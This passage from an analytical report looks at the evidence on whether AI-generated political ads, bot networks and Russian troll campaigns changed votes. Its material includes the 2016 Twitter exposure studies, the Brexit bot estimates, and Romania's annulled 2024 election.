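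After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. These totals are what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not what they paid for AI. They include the full amount spent on showing an advertisement even if it contains only a few seconds of AI-generated video.

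The totals are probably too low. Researchers found the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI in the footage, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They would miss an advertisement with an AI-written script and ordinary pictures. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, so disclaimers are of limited help in finding them.

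Total advertising spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $137 million is about 2% of that, but it bought far more exposure than any covert operation described here is known to have had. At an assumed price of $25 per thousand showings, it would pay for about 5.5 billion showings, and at $100, nearly 1.4 billion. Many would go to the same voters in contested states, but sponsors could choose who saw them.

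Campaigns have also become less afraid of a bad reaction. A November 2025 study found that they were wary of generative AI because they expected criticism from the media and the public, according to PolitiFact. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was making it seem normal. AI material about Talarico came from both covert operators and open advertising. A voter who remembers seeing a fake Talarico may not remember which of these it came from, which is a problem for any survey of foreign propaganda's reach.

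### What "did not sway voters" rests on

Three kinds of evidence could support a claim that this material did not sway the midterms. Researchers could compare the votes of people who saw it with those of similar people who did not, test the advertisements in randomised experiments, or ask experts. Experts may know a great deal about campaigns, but they can't observe how people would have voted without it.

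NPR headlined its report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try after heavy losses. This is the judgement of professionals on the losing side, and it doesn't measure the ads' effect.

The election results can't show whether AI advertisements helped their sponsors, either. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, although Republican-affiliated groups had run most of the AI advertisements, and Talarico won in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. But if a sponsor lost a race by four percentage points, its advertisement could have gained it a point or cost it one, and the result wouldn't show which.

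CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) is worded more cautiously. Experts told the Singaporean broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and a loss of trust. This is also expert judgement, and the claim about trust needs as much evidence as a claim about votes.

Open Measures, a company that monitors social media, wrote in *After the Vote* that of the actions taken by federal officials, such as lawsuits and the deployment of election monitors, "none appeared to significantly impact election results". This statement did not refer to AI or bots. On election day, thousands of accounts promoted reports of power cuts and faulty machines as signs of a plot against Republican voters. The rumours faded markedly after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Open Measures' evidence comes from watching what people posted, and it did not test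 whether the rumours affected anyone's vote.

Bode and Groome describe work that academic researchers presented at a meeting a few days before the election, too early to assess its outcome. The data covered how people use chatbots and how accurate the answers are. Most users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for advice on whom to support. This makes it less likely that ordinary chatbot use changed many votes, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't cover fake accounts.

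Outsiders may struggle to tell whether an operation is even active. In October 2026, some people suggested that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russia's bots. DiResta (2026) found in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that the evidence did not show this, and that researchers' shrinking access to data made the claim harder to check.

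## What is known about the effect on votes

Researchers can't observe how an election would have gone without a covert campaign. They usually estimate how many votes the campaign changed by comparing voters who saw a lot of it with voters who saw little or none.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Comparing the votes of people who did and didn't see the posts is hard because exposure isn't random. Operators target chosen audiences, platforms show people more of what they already like, and users pick the accounts they follow. Suppose 80% of the people who saw a bot network's posts for candidate A voted for A, and only 45% of everyone else did. That gap could arise because the network won votes or because its posts circulated among people who already supported A.

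Researchers can better estimate the bots' effect on votes by questioning the same people before and after the campaign, because they can then subtract the preference each person started with. But someone already drifting towards a candidate may start following that candidate's supporters and so see more of the bots, in which case the drift caused the exposure. Researchers could avoid this problem by sending troll-style messages to randomly chosen users. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) describes this design as perhaps the most valid but highly unethical.

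Even with random exposure, small effects take enormous surveys to detect. In an evenly split election, the number of people needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in vote share is:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8 / 0.01)² ≈ 39,000

Here 0.25 is the variance of a vote that could go either way, and 2.8 reflects the usual tolerance for false alarms and misses. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take a hundred times as many people, or 3.9 million per group. Knowing people's preferences beforehand reduces these numbers considerably, since most voters don't change their minds. But the main studies of real exposure have had fewer than 1,500 participants each.

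### People who saw Russian accounts

The best evidence about real exposure concerns the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the campaign. The polling company YouGov questioned them in April and late October, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts from the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts, and looked for any from accounts Twitter had attributed to foreign influence operations.

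By the study's estimate, Russian posts could have appeared in the feeds of 32 million Americans, mostly because ordinary users had retweeted them. Exposure was very uneven. One percent of the participants, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of it, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians, though the median participant had no Russian posts.

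The researchers then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Trump since April, and found no sign that they had. They estimated by simulation that the total effect of the exposure was −0.18 percentage points, a tiny movement away from Trump, with a 90% margin of error from −1.15 to 0.78.

Eady and colleagues compare this range with Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin. They call it his closest win, but he won Michigan by only 0.23 points. Wisconsin is still a sensible benchmark because Clinton needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Trump's lead was largest in Wisconsin. The comparison needs two adjustments. First, the study counts people who switched candidates, and each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the top of the range would change the gap by 1.56 points. Second, the range applies only to Twitter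 users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the gap in the whole electorate would change by 0.21 × 1.56, or about 0.33 points.

That is less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin, so the study is fairly good evidence that Russian posts on Twitter did not decide the election. It can't exclude an effect of a few tenths of a point. The margin of error is valid only if nothing else made the heavily exposed people change their votes. The study also doesn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of Democratic emails.

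The results for attitudes also leave room for a small effect. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful change in people's positions on eight policy issues, or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. For all but one of their 18 measures, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But the hidden chatbot persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.034, and Eady and colleagues could have missed an effect that small.

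Bail and colleagues studied a later period, using a list from Twitter of 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts and surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and again in November 2017. All the respondents used Twitter at least three times a week. Interacting with the accounts had no significant effect on six measures of feelings about the other party, political ideology and the political accounts people followed. The people most likely to interact with these accounts followed mainly their own side and were very interested in politics. Even among people who interacted with them, the accounts made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

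The weakness is that only 44 people in the main analysis had their first contact with a troll between the two surveys. A simple comparison of these 44 with the other 1,106 would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot achieved. Using answers from the first survey makes the test more sensitive, but it would probably still miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Bail and colleagues also looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 exposed people. They again found no effect, but their only measure for that period was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and they did not measure votes in either analysis.

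### The estimates for Brexit and Trump

The economists Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera came to a very different conclusion about the same year. In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021), they analysed millions of tweets about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. In a 2018 working paper version of the study, they estimated that bots could account for 1.76 percentage points of Leave's vote share and 3.23 points of Trump's. At face value, Leave would still have won without the bots, with 50.1% of the vote instead of 51.9%, but Trump would almost certainly have lost.

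Their reasoning had three steps:

1. Estimate how many extra tweets people posted after bots tweeted, using ten-minute intervals.
2. Work out what share of people's tweets would have favoured Leave or Trump without those extra tweets.
3. Convert the change in tweets into votes, using the relationship between tweets and votes across British regions or American states.

The first step depends on how bots are defined. The economists flagged an account on any day when it tweeted at least ten times, tweeted at least five times between midnight and 6 a.m., or repeated the same message three times. They also flagged new accounts that tweeted unusually often. An account flagged on more than half its days counted as a bot. These rules classified about 0.2% of accounts as bots, and those accounts produced 12.4% of the Brexit tweets and 8% of the American ones. Half of the supposed bots later disappeared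 from Twitter, compared with about 20% of the supposed humans, so the rules did pick up a real difference between accounts. But they would also misclassify a person who tweeted at least ten times a day on most days.

The economists also had to assume that people respond to bots within ten minutes, while bots don't respond to people that quickly. As some support for this, they point out that when England played Russia at football on 11 June 2016, people tweeted much less about Brexit while bots kept tweeting as before. The results also held up when the economists allowed for the number of news stories, which might have prompted both people and bots to tweet at the same time.

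The third step is the weakest. Regions with many Leave voters produce many Leave tweets, but that doesn't mean an extra tweet produces an extra vote. A Leave supporter who would have tweeted five times about the referendum might tweet ten times because of bots. Her region's share of Leave tweets would rise, and the calculation would convert that rise into extra Leave votes, even though she had already decided to vote Leave. The study's results suggest this was the usual case, since a new tweet from a Leave bot led to about two from human Leave supporters and almost none from Remain supporters.

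The rate used to convert tweets into votes has also become less certain. In the 2018 version, each extra percentage point in Leave's share of tweets was associated with 0.85 points more of the vote (standard error 0.04). In the 2021 version, the figure is 0.51 (standard error 0.50), which is compatible with no relationship. If bots had raised Leave's share of tweets by two points, the older rate would imply 1.7 points more of the vote and the newer one about 1.0, give or take 2. The 2021 rate for the United States is more certain, at 0.60 (standard error 0.19). But Gorodnichenko and colleagues now state that these correlations are not causal, and the main text of the 2021 version leaves out the vote estimates that some newspapers and campaigners still cite.

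About 10% of active human accounts in the Brexit data, and 6% in the American data, appeared to change sides at some point. They tweeted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other side, then tweeted for that other side. But someone who retweets the opposing side may have already changed their mind, and hashtags are a rough guide to what a tweet supports.

| | Eady and colleagues | Gorodnichenko and colleagues |
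|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | Those Twitter attributed to the Russian operation | Any that tweeted like a bot |
| How they measured exposure | Posts in each participant's feed | The timing of bots' and people's tweets |
| How they measured votes | Each participant's reported vote | Totals for regions and states |
| What has to be true | Nothing else made exposed people change their votes | Extra tweets for a side bring it extra votes |

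Eady and colleagues have a much stronger design for studying votes, because it connects what particular people could have seen with how they voted. Gorodnichenko and colleagues have better evidence on whether bots get people tweeting. The two studies also cover different accounts. Domestic bots could have had an effect in 2016 that Eady and colleagues' study of Russian trolls would miss, but the tweet counts in Gorodnichenko and colleagues' study don't establish one.

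### Russian holidays and betting odds

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used Russian public holidays to study the effect of trolling without needing to know who saw which tweets. In the largest set of tweets that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, activity fell by about 35% on those holidays. American voters have no obvious reason to change their minds on International Women's Day or Russia Day, so any difference in American politics on those dates may be due to the reduced trolling.

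On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the implied chance of a Republican victory in 2016 was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays, and the Democrats' chance was higher by about the same amount. A smaller market in Iowa moved the same way. American holidays showed no such pattern. This is the best evidence that Russian trolls had some effect on the race.

Still, betting odds show what gamblers expect, and the analysis covers only 15 holidays. None of them fell in the general-election campaign, because the last was on 12 June 2016 and the researchers had to leave out the next Russian holiday, 4 November. If trolling had changed voters' minds for good, one quiet day would hardly have mattered, so the dip, which lasted about a day, may have reflected that day's talk on Twitter. Almond and colleagues found no effect on the odds for 2020 or on a daily index of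 mood on Twitter.

### Evidence from the years of language models

All the trolls and bots in these studies predate ChatGPT. The agency's staff wrote their posts themselves, and an operation using a language model could reply to far more people in better English. But exposure in 2016 was limited mainly because the posts reached few people outside one party's keenest supporters and competed with a lot of other political material. Better writing wouldn't necessarily change either.

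Nobody seems to have done an equivalent of the study by Eady and colleagues for accounts run by language models. It would require volunteers' feeds, their votes and a reliable list of the fake accounts, and X now makes the feeds and the list much harder to get. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, from November 2026, randomly assigned covert AI persuasion in everyday use, but the persuasion came from a chatbot instead of fake commenters and concerned a policy instead of a candidate. The assessments published after the midterms rest mostly on expert judgement.

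### Romania's annulled election

A campaign of this kind has had its most dramatic consequence in Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off.

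According to the documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The intelligence services thought the methods resembled those of a foreign state. The court held that undeclared money and the manipulation of social media misled voters and gave one candidate an unfair advantage. It did not find that anyone had falsified the count, and it did not estimate how many votes the campaign changed.

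The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the tax authority had traced the funding for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate, and that the campaign ended up helping Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to stir up unrest after the annulment, which he denies, and accused Russia of a long disinformation campaign. Neither the party's money nor the alleged plan shows why people voted as they did. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on secret intelligence alone.

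Officials can find that a candidate or his backers broke the rules on manipulation without determining whether this changed any votes. To show that the campaign changed votes, someone would have to compare voters who saw it with similar voters who didn't, and nobody has published such a comparison for Romania.

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu. If the people the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to supply about one in six of Georgescu's votes to explain his place in the run-off. An effect that large is conceivable for a candidate few people had heard of, since opinions of unfamiliar candidates are easier to change, but it is far larger than any study has measured for fake accounts.

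The race for second place was much closer. Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than nine million, so a campaign that took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi could have decided who faced Georgescu in the run-off.

The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025, and his ally George Simion won about 41% in the first round before losing to Nicușor Dan. Many Romanians evidently wanted a candidate like Georgescu, though anger about the annulment may have added to Simion's vote. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Romania is a stronger example of this kind of indirect effect, because the court's response certainly changed the course of the election, whether or not the TikTok accounts changed any votes.

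### How small effects add up

A voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap changes by two:

change in the gap = 2 × people reached × share who switch

Suppose five million people vote. One operation reaches 500,000 of them with a weak message, and 1% switch to its side. Another has real conversations with only 5,000 people but persuades 21% of them. The table also includes a third case, in which the weak message leads 1% of the people it reaches, all of whom support the other side, to stay home.

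| Operation | People who change | Change in the gap | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak message to 500,000, 1% switch | 5,000 | 10,000 votes | 0.2 points |
| Conversation with 5,000, 21% switch | 1,050 | 2,100 votes | 0.04 points |
| Weak message to 500,000, 1% stay at home | 5,000 | 5,000 votes | 0.1 points |

The second operation would need nearly 24,000 conversations to match the first. Reach can therefore matter more than persuasiveness, which is a reason to take dull, repetitive bots seriously.

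The 1% and 21% come from Velez and colleagues, who asked whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month. The researchers treated the question as an imaginary ballot and counted neutral answers as votes against, so a person who moved from neutral to mild support counted as a new vote in favor. These rates don't measure switching between candidates, where preferences are usually firmer. The 1% was also indistinguishable from zero. In the first example, its margin of error ranges from a loss of 16,000 votes to a gain of 37,000. A reply seen in passing on X would probably have less effect than eight weeks of using a chatbot.

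### Close races and rival messages

Small effects can matter because elections are sometimes extremely close. A change of 0.2 points would be too small for any poll to detect, but it would have been enough to reverse the 2000 presidential result in Florida, where 537 votes separated the candidates. Vargiu and Nai argue that political advertising can matter a great deal in a tight race even though its effect is less than one percentage point, and Velez and colleagues make the same argument about the tiny effect they found. An operator can also concentrate on a few districts. Sustained exposure to one side does sometimes move votes. Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite research which found that Republicans gained votes where cable companies introduced Fox News.

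In a race decided by 537 votes, propaganda, the weather or a badly designed ballot paper could each have changed the winner. The narrow margin is not evidence that the propaganda had an effect, or that any effect helped the side the operators wanted.

The opposing case is that rival messages cancel one another out. Voters hear from both campaigns, journalists, friends and family, and a candidate who notices an attack can answer it. Vargiu and Nai point out that experiments with one chatbot leave out the many competing messages in real political settings. Bail and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments in which the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections was zero. If professional campaigns with real names and large budgets struggle to change votes, an anonymous account with few followers should struggle more. Bot operations on opposite sides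 may also cancel out, since the margin stays the same if each side wins over 5,000 of the other's voters.

Opposing messages cancel out only if the reply reaches the people who saw the attack. A campaign can't reply to a rumour it hasn't noticed, and a fake video released on the last day leaves little time to reply. In primaries and local races, voters also know less about the candidates, and there may be few rival messages. The argument is strong for a well-covered national contest, though, and fits the measurements from 2016. A covert campaign has the best chance of changing the result in a close race that gets little attention, and researchers have studied those races least.

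### Effects on turnout

An operation can affect an election by changing who votes, even if it changes no one's preference. Bail and colleagues cite evidence that the Internet Research Agency tried to discourage Black Americans from voting by spreading negative messages about Clinton. Persuading a Clinton supporter to stay at home would help Trump half as much as winning that person's vote, but it might be easier.

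Eady and colleagues, in one measure, counted people who had preferred one candidate in April and then abstained, voted for a third party or switched to the opponent. The estimated effect was −0.4 points, again slightly against Trump and indistinguishable from zero. The posts also mostly did not reach Democrats, whom the operation would have needed to discourage. But the sample was too small to say much about any one group. If it matched the adult population, it would have included fewer than 200 Black Americans, so a campaign that kept 1% or 2% of them from voting would not have shown up.

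Propaganda could also raise turnout. Before the 2024 election, conversations with chatbots that favoured one candidate led that candidate's supporters to say they were slightly more likely to vote, and the petition experiments gained signatures mainly from people who already agreed. A bot network that mostly reaches people who already agree with it, as the Russian accounts did, might therefore get a few more of them to vote without persuading anyone. Researchers could test this by matching volunteers' feeds with official records of who voted, which are public in most American states and more reliable than self-reports. In 2019, Bail and colleagues suggested linking their data to such records.
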